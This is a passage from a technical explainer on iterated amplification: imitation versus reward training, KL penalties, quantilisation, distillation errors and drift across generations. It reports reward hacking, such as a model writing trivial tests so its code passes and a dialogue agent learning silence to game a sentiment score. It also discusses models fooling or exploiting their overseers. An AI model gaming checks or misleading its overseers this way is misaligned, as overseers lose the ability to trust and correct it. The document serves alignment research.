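The coded H in the 2018 shortest-path task worked in much the same way, by comparing the model's suggestions with random ones. A model that copies the results can learn what reward training would have taught it, using roughly the same amount of computation. Christiano warned that this way of dividing the problem is dangerous for the same reason that reward training is. He hoped to find a safer one, but granted that trial and error may be the only option for some problems.

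Maximising approval suits codebreaking because recovering the secret message shows that an attack works. A transit report can't be checked that way, because the results take years to come in. *An overview of 11 proposals* raises the same problem for approval-based amplification in general. If it takes a long time to find out which ideas are bad, the method may at first look much more capable than it is.

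Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) records a similar change of direction in experiments with people. In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to divide up a task and asked them to divide up the evaluation of other people's answers. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would choose between two proposed answers. Ought gave four reasons:

- Experts who can already produce good answers should do so, and the same goes for machine learning systems.
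- Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku puzzle.
- Dividing up any interesting task took an extremely large tree of work.
- A demonstration shows the intended behaviour but doesn't define better and worse, which a model needs if it can't copy exactly.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was describing an album review honestly. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question produced two competing answers, and another judge had to choose between them in the same way. After several months, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. The trees of questions were still too large, and one ran for over two months, with 22 participants, 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work, without producing a final choice. Ought's experience gives little support to the idea that evaluation is easier than generation for a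 group whose members each see only a fragment, though it may be easier for one person looking at one answer.

Christiano also thought that copying answers instead of training on reward would not avoid the hardest part of the problem, because any version of the scheme needs an overseer who understands a model's actions well enough to evaluate them. If developers can build such an overseer, they can use its ratings for training. Without one, he expected copying to run into problems too.

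### An overseer that searches for the best-rated answer

Saunders argued that the choice of objective may matter less than it seems. He compared two ways of updating a model on a question. In what he called the imitation update, the program starts with the model's own answer, samples many alternatives, and keeps whichever the amplified overseer rates highest. It then trains the model to give that answer. In the reward update, known as REINFORCE, the model samples an answer $X$ and the program changes the model's parameters in the direction

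$$R(Y, X)\,\nabla \log M(X \mid Y)$$

where $Y$ is the question. High-rated answers become more likely relative to low-rated ones. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both updates converge on the answer that the overseer rates most highly. Saunders expected practical differences. The imitation update could be faster when human data gives the model a good start, and less surprising because it uses only processes that people demonstrated. The reward update could be faster when that start is poor or the demonstration is hard to reproduce.

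Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that both updates are reward training, since the first combines random search with reward. He said that imitation would mean collecting the amplified overseer's answers to many questions and training the model on them. Dai made the related point that if the overseer deliberately limits its search, perhaps for safety, a copy should reproduce the result of that limited search rather than the best answer that exists.

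Saunders answered that he meant imitation of a person who is free to do anything, including search every possible output. How to safely limit searching was still an open question.

The transit reports show why the limit matters. Suppose that the overseer asks the current model for ten drafts and returns the one with the highest rating. The confident report makes up one draft in 1,000, so the chance that at least one of the ten is confident is

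$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%$$

A perfect copy of this overseer writes the confident report 1% of the time. Reward training on the same question might sample 100,000 drafts. About 100 of them would be confident, and training would make the confident report more likely each time it appeared. So Dai and Shah are right about a single round.

Repeated rounds bring the result much closer to what Saunders described. In the second generation, the overseer chooses from ten drafts that were each chosen from ten, so the search has in effect covered 100 of the original drafts. The confident report's share rises to about 10% in the second generation, 63% in the third and over 99.9% in the fourth. This happens even though the calculation assumes perfect copying and each search covers only ten drafts. The outcome is still anchored, because the people in the tree, working as set up, would have chosen that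 report. Preventing it would require a limit on search that applies across generations, or later overseers who notice what earlier ones missed.

Dai still preferred to have the overseer do the searching. An overseer knows the situation that calls for a search and can decide how many candidates to try and how to avoid ones likely to exploit a flaw in the rating. A training algorithm applies the same rule everywhere, which the developers have to choose in advance. Christiano thought the flaws needed fixing anyway, since a competitive system has to be able to search for highly rated actions when people use it. Saunders hoped that the overseer could examine each new sample with more computing power than the last, or reject many good answers to avoid a few bad ones, but he didn't describe either idea as worked out.

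### Incentives to fool the overseer

Ordinary reward training can make the problem worse than the transit example suggests, because it adds up rewards over many steps. A model may learn to take an early action that makes high ratings easier to get later. Approval-based amplification can avoid this by rating each answer separately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule, in which the overseer rates each action by how useful it expects the action to be later, but training never passes reward from later steps back to earlier ones.

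In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reward training led it to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but the code did badly on separate high-quality tests. With the one-step rule, the model had a lower measured score but wrote much better code, and nobody had to notice the cheating for this to work.

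Farquhar and colleagues also prove that under this rule the model no longer gains from influencing future states and rewards, but still gains from influencing the rating of its present action, for instance by making a person believe that a bad plan will turn out well. Flattery in a single reply is one such failure. The rule also requires overseers to rate actions on expected rather than observed results. In another of the paper's experiments, strategies that took several steps to exploit the reward could return when ratings depended on outcomes. A model trained under the rule may also miss excellent strategies that its overseer can't understand, which reduces one of the main advantages of reward over copying.

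An early comparison by the research organisation FAR AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), ranked training methods by the chance that the main system will exploit a helper, meaning another model that supervises or supports its training:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
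| Debate and similar forms of assisted oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |

Imitative amplification creates little incentive to exploit flaws in the helper, because copying gives no extra credit for finding them and the helper does better by avoiding questions that would make it fail. The ability to exploit them is high, because the helper consults copies of itself and may know its own weaknesses. FAR AI calls the ranking subjective. As evidence that capable systems have exploitable weaknesses, it cites an attack on the Go program KataGo, in which a rival program trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. An overseer can therefore be far better than any person and still have faults that a weaker optimiser can find.

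### Staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty that developers use to soften a handoff is also a way to get some of the benefit of reward without giving up imitation entirely. For an imitator $b$ and a new model $q$, the full objective is

$$J_\beta(q) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim q}[R(A)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) = \sum_A q(A)\log\frac{q(A)}{b(A)}$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to optimal control theory. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and at $\beta = 0$ only the reward counts. The model that maximises the objective has a simple form, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives:

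$$q^*(A) = \frac{b(A)\,e^{R(A)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the imitator with every answer reweighted by its reward. If two answers have the same rating, one stays as likely relative to the other as it was before, so the model keeps the imitator's habits wherever the overseer is indifferent. Where ratings differ, the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. For the three transit reports, the formula gives:

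| Penalty strength, $\beta$ | Careful | Brief | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 81.5% | 18.3% | 0.12% |
| 0.04 | 82.9% | 1.7% | 15.4% |
| 0.02 | 3.5% | less than 0.01% | 96.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common penalty in reward training on tasks with checkable answers, and treats a penalty of 1 as a severe stress test. A penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, so these numbers can't be compared directly across tasks. In the transit example, though, halving the penalty from 0.04 to 0.02 is enough to make the model usually give the confident report.

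According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty holds the model to the imitator's level unless the imitator is already good, while a weak one lets the model exploit mistakes in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that even a strong penalty keeps highly rated wrong answers rare only if the imitator rarely gives them.

The frequency of very large rating errors also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true value plus an error. If very large errors are rare enough, a developer who relaxes the penalty gets models of higher and higher true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones are much more common, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the imitator. The reward models they measured looked consistent with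 the first, safer case. A scale from 0 to 1 rules out arbitrarily high rewards, but a bad answer can still get the top mark.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search in another way. The system ranks the imitator's possible answers by expected value and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. No answer can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitator. In the transit example, the probability of the confident report would rise from 0.1% to 10%, because it makes up a tenth of the top 1%. Dai suggested quantilising instead of maximising, but worried that the system would miss the best plans and fall behind rivals trained on reward. He also knew of no way to decide how cautious it needed to be.

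### Behaviour that no person would show

Both the KL penalty and quantilisation measure distance from a model of a person, not from the person. Cohen and colleagues show how much this difference can matter. Suppose the person being imitated is a trusted planner who would never hide a safety report, but the imitator is uncertain of this and gives the action a probability of 0.001. This prediction is nearly perfect, and the KL divergence from planner to imitator, which imitation learning reduces, is only about 0.001. Now suppose a reward-trained agent also hides the report once in 1,000 times. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the planner is infinite, because it sometimes does something the planner never does.

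An ideal imitator would still have this kind of uncertainty. The theorem in the paper concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person, gives shorter programs more weight, and discounts those whose predictions fail. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the planner well. Write another that makes the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, such as a request to plan a driverless line, and from then on takes whatever actions earn the most reward.
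2. Until that event, both programs fit the planner's record equally well, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
3. The altered program needs some extra text to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions. If this takes $\Delta$ bits, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
4. When the event occurs, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour at a total KL cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

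If the extra text took 20 bits, it would add about 14 nats to the KL divergence (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). This amount is added only once, however long the agent then continues. More demonstrations help very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Iterated amplification regularly produces new situations, since each generation's overseer works with assistants unlike any it had before. New demonstrations can cover some of these situations, but only after someone has encountered them.

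Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. A reward-trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second program scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. The experimenters therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

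The agent with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher encouraged silence from the student, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish this pattern, and continuing it then took almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewards into the episode. The agent with 10 nats used nearly its whole budget trying to make every reply empty, but did not succeed.

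A separate language model, GPT-3.5, compared the teachers' behaviour:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model or 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty anything to which the imitator gives a probability of at least one in $e^{10}$, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher repeatedly staying silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore probably further from the people who wrote the training data than from the imitator. With the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of silence, even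 though the budget per token was smaller. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could miss a complete change of behaviour near the start.

The experiment supports the claim that an imitator allows simple behaviour unlike a person's, and that reward training will find it. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the most rewarding strategy. The result was also bad rather than catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which in theory solves the problem, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A reader of the paper objected that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A penalty that reliably excluded unfamiliar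 behaviour would also exclude those steps.

### A reference point that moves

*DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. It rewards final answers that match known ones, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model but isn't possible for a transit report. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it makes training more stable, but periodically replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model in training so that the penalty doesn't stop the model from improving.

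An amplification loop would do something similar if each generation were trained on rewards with a penalty for straying from the previous generation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates that, if the rewards stay the same, $k$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ should have the same optimum as one round with penalty $\beta/k$. In its experiments, resetting the reference point for the penalty produced better true results than one long stage of training, so the method can be useful in practice, though this calculation doesn't explain why. But for the transit reports, 25 generations with a penalty of 1 would lead to the same mixture as one round with a penalty of 0.04, with 15.4% confident reports. After 50 generations the share would be 96.5%, even though no single generation would have moved far from the one before it.

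Later overseers might rate the confident report lower, because better assistants could point out the missing risks. Developers could also train a new imitator of the amplified overseer each round and use it as the reference. This would add new human decisions, but the person making them would rely on advice from models that earlier rounds had already shifted.

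## Copying errors and how they grow from one generation to the next

Training a model to copy its amplified overseer does not reward it for finding answers that the overseer would overrate. But only a perfect copy is sure to keep the overseer's judgement, and nobody can train one. A copying error is any difference between what the amplified overseer would output and what the distilled model outputs. Some copying errors only make the model less useful, but others stop it from reflecting the judgement of the people it imitates, or multiply in later generations.

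### When the student can't do what its overseer does

Researchers who work on distillation call the new model the student and the system it copies the teacher. In iterated amplification, the teacher gets more capable every generation, but the student has limited parameters and training, so the teacher will eventually give answers that the student can't reproduce. Telling the student to copy the teacher "as closely as possible" then doesn't specify what counts as close.

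Christiano's example, in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time and takes about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't move that fast. It can stack the blocks in 10 seconds, which the person never does, or it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. If $q$ stands for the robot's probabilities, the copying formula gives it a score of

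$$0.95\,\log q(\text{fast success}) + 0.05\,\log q(\text{failure})$$

The robot can't improve the first term, so it scores best by failing every time. Succeeding slowly doesn't raise its score, because the demonstrations never show a slow success. Christiano points out that other natural measures of closeness also favour constant failure. It gives the robot the best chance of doing what the person does on any given try, and it makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person.

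For blocks, developers could measure closeness by where the blocks end up, but written answers have no such obvious measure. Suppose the amplified overseer writes a timetable in which twelve bus lines all meet the same trains. A student that reproduces six lines correctly and guesses the rest has copied half the plan, but many passengers will miss their trains. Running a bus every ten minutes on every line would serve them better, though that timetable would have little in common with the overseer's.

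Even the choice between two versions of KL divergence can change the outcome. Forward KL, which behavioural cloning uses, penalises a student for leaving out things the teacher does, while reverse KL penalises it for doing things the teacher wouldn't do. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a teacher whose choices form two separate peaks and a student that can only produce one. In such a case, an overseer might schedule a bus for 7:00 half the time and 7:30 the other half, to meet one of two trains. A student trained with forward KL centres its choices on 7:15 and tends to miss both trains, while one trained with reverse KL settles on either 7:00 or 7:30.

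Reverse KL can pass on the form of an answer without the content, even though it may seem better for keeping a student anchored. In an experiment from *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student trained with reverse KL laid out a chain of calculations in exactly the teacher's format but got most of the numbers it had to look up wrong, such as 0135 instead of 8135. A student trained with forward KL on the same teacher got the numbers right. A transit report with wrong figures like the first student's would still look like the overseer's work, and a reader who checked only its reasoning might miss them.

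Distilling from a more capable teacher can also produce a less capable student. Song and Zheng describe a study in which, for a student of fixed size and a fixed amount of training, stronger teachers improved the student's results up to a point and then made them worse. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the most capable teacher in its tests failed to improve the student, because the teacher's word-by-word scores didn't distinguish the student's right answers from its wrong ones. In iterated amplification, a successful round of amplification could therefore be followed by a less capable model. More training or a larger student would help, but both make each generation more expensive.

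### Teachers who simplify

Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. Developers would raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning, lower it again, and then look for another way to improve the model's performance. This keeps the answers simple enough for the model to learn from, but the overseer has to hold back some of its ability.

Christiano worked out a related idea in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. It involves a person, Hugh, an AI called Arthur, and a second AI, Eva, who acts as a judge:

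1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which is Hugh's.
3. Arthur learns to make his results look like Hugh's.
4. Hugh must always complete the task, but within that limit he tries to make his results look like Arthur's.

In the block example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds, and Arthur could then copy a success instead of a failure. Nobody scores Arthur on success, so he has no success measure to exploit, and only Hugh searches for ways to do the task.

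Arthur can learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all, although each of them can move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells them apart, or he won't know what to change. Christiano accepted that the abilities they share may be much weaker than either's own. Developers would still need amplification to go further, and he was less certain that it would work from this starting point.

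The full procedure takes a lot of human work, so Christiano would use it only for occasional checks once Arthur was in use. The system would pause before carrying out an action, and Hugh would write his own version without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which version was Arthur's, and Arthur would lose a point if she guessed correctly.

Researchers already do something like this informally. Christiano notes in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that people who train imitators tend to demonstrate tasks that current systems can manage, using methods those systems can copy. The successor is still based on what people did, but those people worked in an unusual way to suit the machine. For example, a planner who writes only timetables that a small model can follow may leave out the exceptions that made the original timetable good.

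### Duller copies and copies that pass inspection

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky asked how quickly the case for trusting an imitator weakens as the copy becomes less exact. He valued exact imitation because it avoids a problem with training a system to pass checks. Developers can test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes by running it, but it is much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trusted programmer would write only what the programmer would have written, so it wouldn't add a hidden transmitter.

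He considered several ways in which a copy could be inexact:

| How the copy differs from the person | What remains of the reason to trust it |
|---|---|
| It behaves just like the person, but with 5 fewer IQ points | Most of it. A slightly duller programmer is unlikely to hide a transmitter. |
| Its outputs are numerically close to the person's | Very little, if something clever chooses where the small differences go |
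| People who examine its outputs can't tell them from the person's | None, for any harm that the examiners can't detect |

A slightly less capable copy of a human planner might overlook a cheaper route. A copy trained only to pass inspection might understate every cost by 3%, if the inspectors couldn't notice an error that small. The second copy could match the planner's reports more closely than the first and still do more damage. Developers can train a model to imitate a person more closely on average, but they have no known way to ensure that the remaining errors only make it less capable.

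Like Christiano, Yudkowsky thought that copying someone exactly demands more ability than doing the task well. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. He concluded that a model that could copy people exactly would probably have to be more intelligent than they are, and developers would first need a reason to trust it.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect imitators to "mess up all over the place", and aimed to ensure that being much duller wouldn't make them misaligned. He hoped to do this by having a smarter overseer examine how each model reached its answers, and by searching for situations in which it would behave especially badly. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the person's good qualities would survive in an imperfect copy of the person, and then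 in an imperfect copy of a group of those copies. Neither had evidence on this, and it remains one of the main disagreements about the scheme, because every later generation is an imperfect copy of a group of copies.

### How many samples would expose rare bad outputs?

Yudkowsky used a simple calculation to show how little an imitator has to differ from people to cause serious harm. Suppose a tree of imitators exchanges a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) messages, and bad substitutes for a billion ($10^9$) of them would be enough to corrupt its answer. A model then needs to move only a fraction

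$$\delta = \frac{10^9}{10^{15}} = 10^{-6}$$

of its probability from messages the person might send to bad ones. Every message the person really might send becomes slightly less likely under this model than under a faithful one. If the faithful model gives a message probability $p$, the other gives it $(1-\delta)p$. Each real message that developers collect therefore favours the faithful model by

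$$\ln\frac{p}{(1-\delta)p} = -\ln(1-\delta) \approx 0.000001 \text{ nats}$$

After $n$ messages, the odds in favour of the faithful model have grown by a factor of about $e^{n\delta}$. To reach 1,000 to 1, developers need $n = \ln(1000)/10^{-6}$, or about 6.9 million messages. Yudkowsky assumed that each message takes a person a day of thought, so the test would require about 19,000 years of human work.

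Yudkowsky doubled this figure, to about 14 million messages, for a version of the scheme in which developers compare a million predictors and throw out the unfaithful ones. That many predictors could place different bets, and a thousand of them might gain a 1,000-to-1 lead before the test caught up. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He called the mathematics tricky but didn't give a method.

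The calculation assumes that developers collect messages at random and only compare probabilities. They could do much better if they knew which situations produced the bad messages, since they could then test those situations directly. The result is the same whether the bad messages are accidents or a model chooses them to serve its own aim, though chosen ones would do more harm. In either case, ordinary training will do little to remove the bad messages, because removing them would improve the model's score under the copying formula by only a millionth of a nat per message, which is easy to lose among the random variations of a training run.

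### Imitators that ask for help

Developers could build an imitator that stops when it isn't sure what the person would do, instead of looking for rare bad outputs afterwards. The usual penalty for straying from an imitator amounts to the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", which Cohen and colleagues would replace with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The trusted planner's record fits two descriptions equally well, and they differ only on whether the planner would publish the safety report for a driverless line. A cautious imitator could give each action the lowest probability that any remaining description assigns it, and ask for help the rest of the time. When the first driverless line arrives, the two descriptions predict opposite actions, so the imitator always asks. If they had instead given publication probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, it would publish the report with probability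 0.7, hide it with probability 0.1, and ask with probability 0.2.

Cohen and colleagues put a formal limit on how often an imitator of this general kind does things the trusted person wouldn't do. The ideal method takes far too much computation to run, so any real system would need an approximation, and the guarantee might not hold for it. In iterated amplification, each generation also brings new kinds of assistants and new questions, so a cautious imitator would need the trusted person's input most often just when the loop was making progress. The method works only if at least one of the descriptions it compares is right, and a student too small to represent its overseer may not have an accurate one.

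### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model writes a plan one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. One copying error can therefore put the model in a situation its training never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic account of this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a behavioural clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in each situation that the expert would reach, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps.

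For example, suppose a clone follows a plan of 100 steps and makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps as long as everything is familiar. If every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it makes 4.9 mistakes per plan on average. If it could always recover, it would make 0.1. Doubling the plan to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average to 18.8 if the clone never recovers, but only doubles it to 0.2 if it always does.

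Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, collects the expert's advice in the situations that the student gets itself into:

1. Train a student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student do the task, mistakes included.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the student reached.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the student's own situations. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$, the length of the task. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake can't be undone, and the advantage then disappears.

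Later work has shown that plain cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the log-probability objective, the same one used in the copying formula. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays on a fixed scale and one suitably simple model handles all the steps. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks gave no worse results. They also found that asking the expert during training brings no general improvement unless further assumptions hold. But when every step has its own reward and the expert sometimes acts at random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable.

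These favourable results require a student that can represent the expert, which a student with a capacity mismatch can't do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) examined such students and measured the factor by which a trained model does worse than the best model of its kind. For any objective based on predicting the next word, this factor grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other kinds of objective can avoid this growth in principle. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of a task from 50 to 450 steps and similarly concluded that a student's inability to represent its expert may compound errors more than a shortage of demonstrations does.

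Plain cloning also does badly when the expert makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that sees only a corrupted version of the expert. Learning from fixed demonstrations then becomes exponentially harder as tasks get longer, while learning from advice on the student's own attempts avoids this problem. An amplified overseer that relies on faulty assistants is arguably a corrupted version of the ideal tree, so this result may describe later generations better than the more optimistic one does.

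Copying errors can be even worse in physical control. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a clone's errors can grow exponentially when its actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the problem looks milder when actions come from a fixed list, as words do.

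### What happened when developers tried this on language models

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. The student writes an answer, and at each word the teacher supplies the probabilities it would give each possible next word. The student then adjusts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the leading open models whose developers have used it. A person can't write down probabilities for every possible word, so in iterated amplification the teacher would probably have to be a model of the amplified overseer.

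The method relies on a teacher that can give good advice after a student's mistake. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), teachers continued students' unfinished answers to mathematics problems from various points. When the student was on the wrong track, the teacher reached the right answer less often the later it took over. The paper therefore proposes training on the whole answer when the student succeeds, but only on the opening part when it fails.

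Yu and colleagues found a stranger failure, in which student models learned to repeat themselves, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training, although the objective did not explicitly reward repetition. When a sentence has already appeared many times, a language model assigns a high probability to its appearing again, so the teacher's predictions moved towards the student's. Sixteen repetitions cut the measured KL divergence between them by a factor of 63. When the researchers had the teacher continue from a student's loop, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

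By the standard of Ross and colleagues' bound, a teacher's advice is valuable because the teacher can recover from mistakes, and this teacher does not recover. A person reading the same answer would almost certainly stop after the second or third repetition, which is a reason to keep real people involved in supplying the target. The result also undermines checking for anchoring by measuring how often the student and teacher agree on the next word. They agreed almost perfectly inside the loop, even though the teacher would be very unlikely to write that answer from the beginning.

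Yu and colleagues got better results by training where the student and teacher disagreed. Training on only the 60% of positions with the closest match raised the student's average accuracy from 6.9% to 7.2%, while using only the 20% with the worst match raised it to 14.6%. The largest disagreements included words that the teacher ranked highly but the student hardly ever wrote, so a student learning only from its own attempts would seldom learn to use them. Supplying those words directly, and limiting the corrections for words to which the teacher gave a very low probability, raised accuracy to about 20% and cut the average answer to a third of its length.

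Training can also stall. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that, across several models and tasks, the student's loss stopped falling while a substantial part of its mismatch with the teacher remained.

### Drift across generations

A faulty copy does limited damage if developers can compare it with its overseer. In iterated amplification, however, the next overseer consults that copy, so its errors enter the answers that a later model learns. A small calculation shows how strongly the growth of these errors depends on what happens to a wrong subanswer.

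Suppose that the student departs from its overseer on one question in 1,000, so $\epsilon = 0.001$. The overseer asks three subquestions each time, and a wrong subanswer spoils the overseer's own answer with probability $s$. If $r_n$ is the share of questions on which generation $n$ departs from what the ideal tree would have answered, then $r_1 = \epsilon$ and

$$r_{n+1} = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\left[1-(1-s\,r_n)^3\right]$$

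| Chance that a wrong subanswer spoils the answer, $s$ | 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3% | 10% | 73% |

The copying is equally good in all three rows, but the rows differ in $3s$, the average number of answers that each wrong subanswer spoils. When $3s$ is below one, errors from old generations fade and the total levels off. At one, errors build up slowly, and above one they multiply until most answers are wrong. Better copying only delays the growth in the last row. If the student made only one mistake in 10,000, the same growth would occur about six generations later.

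The calculation treats errors on different subquestions as independent, counts a trivial difference the same as a disastrous one, and assumes that two errors never cancel out. It also keeps $\epsilon$ constant, although the overseer's answers become harder to copy as the overseer improves. Real overseers can reduce $s$ by asking the same thing in two ways or by voting within one tree. In the permutation experiments, $s$ was close to 1 because one wrong subanswer nearly always ruined the result, but the loop still worked because X kept training on the easy questions that everything else depended on. Zhang and Parkes added consistency checks to their addition loop, but accumulating errors still forced them to stop after 22 rounds.

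Training on a limited sample causes a different kind of drift. Suppose the overseer mentions flood risk in one transit report out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 reports. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If that model then never mentions flood risk when it becomes the overseer, later generations can't learn about it, and the loss is permanent unless somebody puts the subject back.

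### Teachers that are themselves copies

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) measured drift directly in a short chain of copies. A 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, stood in for the human experts. They trained a smaller teacher on the oracle's answers, and trained the student first on similar answers and then to match the teacher. The tasks were summarising, translating and following instructions. Because the oracle was a model, they could calculate how far the student was from both the teacher and the oracle.

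When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking, because the student improves its match by copying the teacher's imperfections. The student also got closer to the teacher on prompts that weren't in its training data, so this isn't ordinary overfitting, and a developer who could compare the student only with the teacher would have seen steady progress.

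Teacher hacking didn't appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Using fewer prompts with more answers to each made the student drift further from the oracle, though its distance from the teacher was almost the same. Tiapkin and colleagues also found a possible warning sign that can be measured without an oracle. With new answers, the student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

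The remedy is easy to apply in a loop whose overseer is mostly made of models, since such an overseer can keep producing new answers. But it only stops the student from picking up accidents of one set of answers, and can't remove the teacher's consistent mistakes, which a student that imitates it accurately will learn. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tested this by training a teacher to write "tha" in place of "the", and the student learned the error. More worryingly for a system that gives advice, *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) traces some students' confident false statements to overconfidence that their teachers had learned in reward training. Tiapkin and colleagues' chain also had only two links and no amplification, so it doesn't show whether errors would fade or multiply over twenty generations.

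### Fresh human data in every round

Developers can collect new demonstrations from people for each generation, which gives people a chance to restore things that earlier copies lost, such as the mention of flood risk. The 2018 algorithm did this on a small scale, with the coded H supplying new transcripts throughout training.

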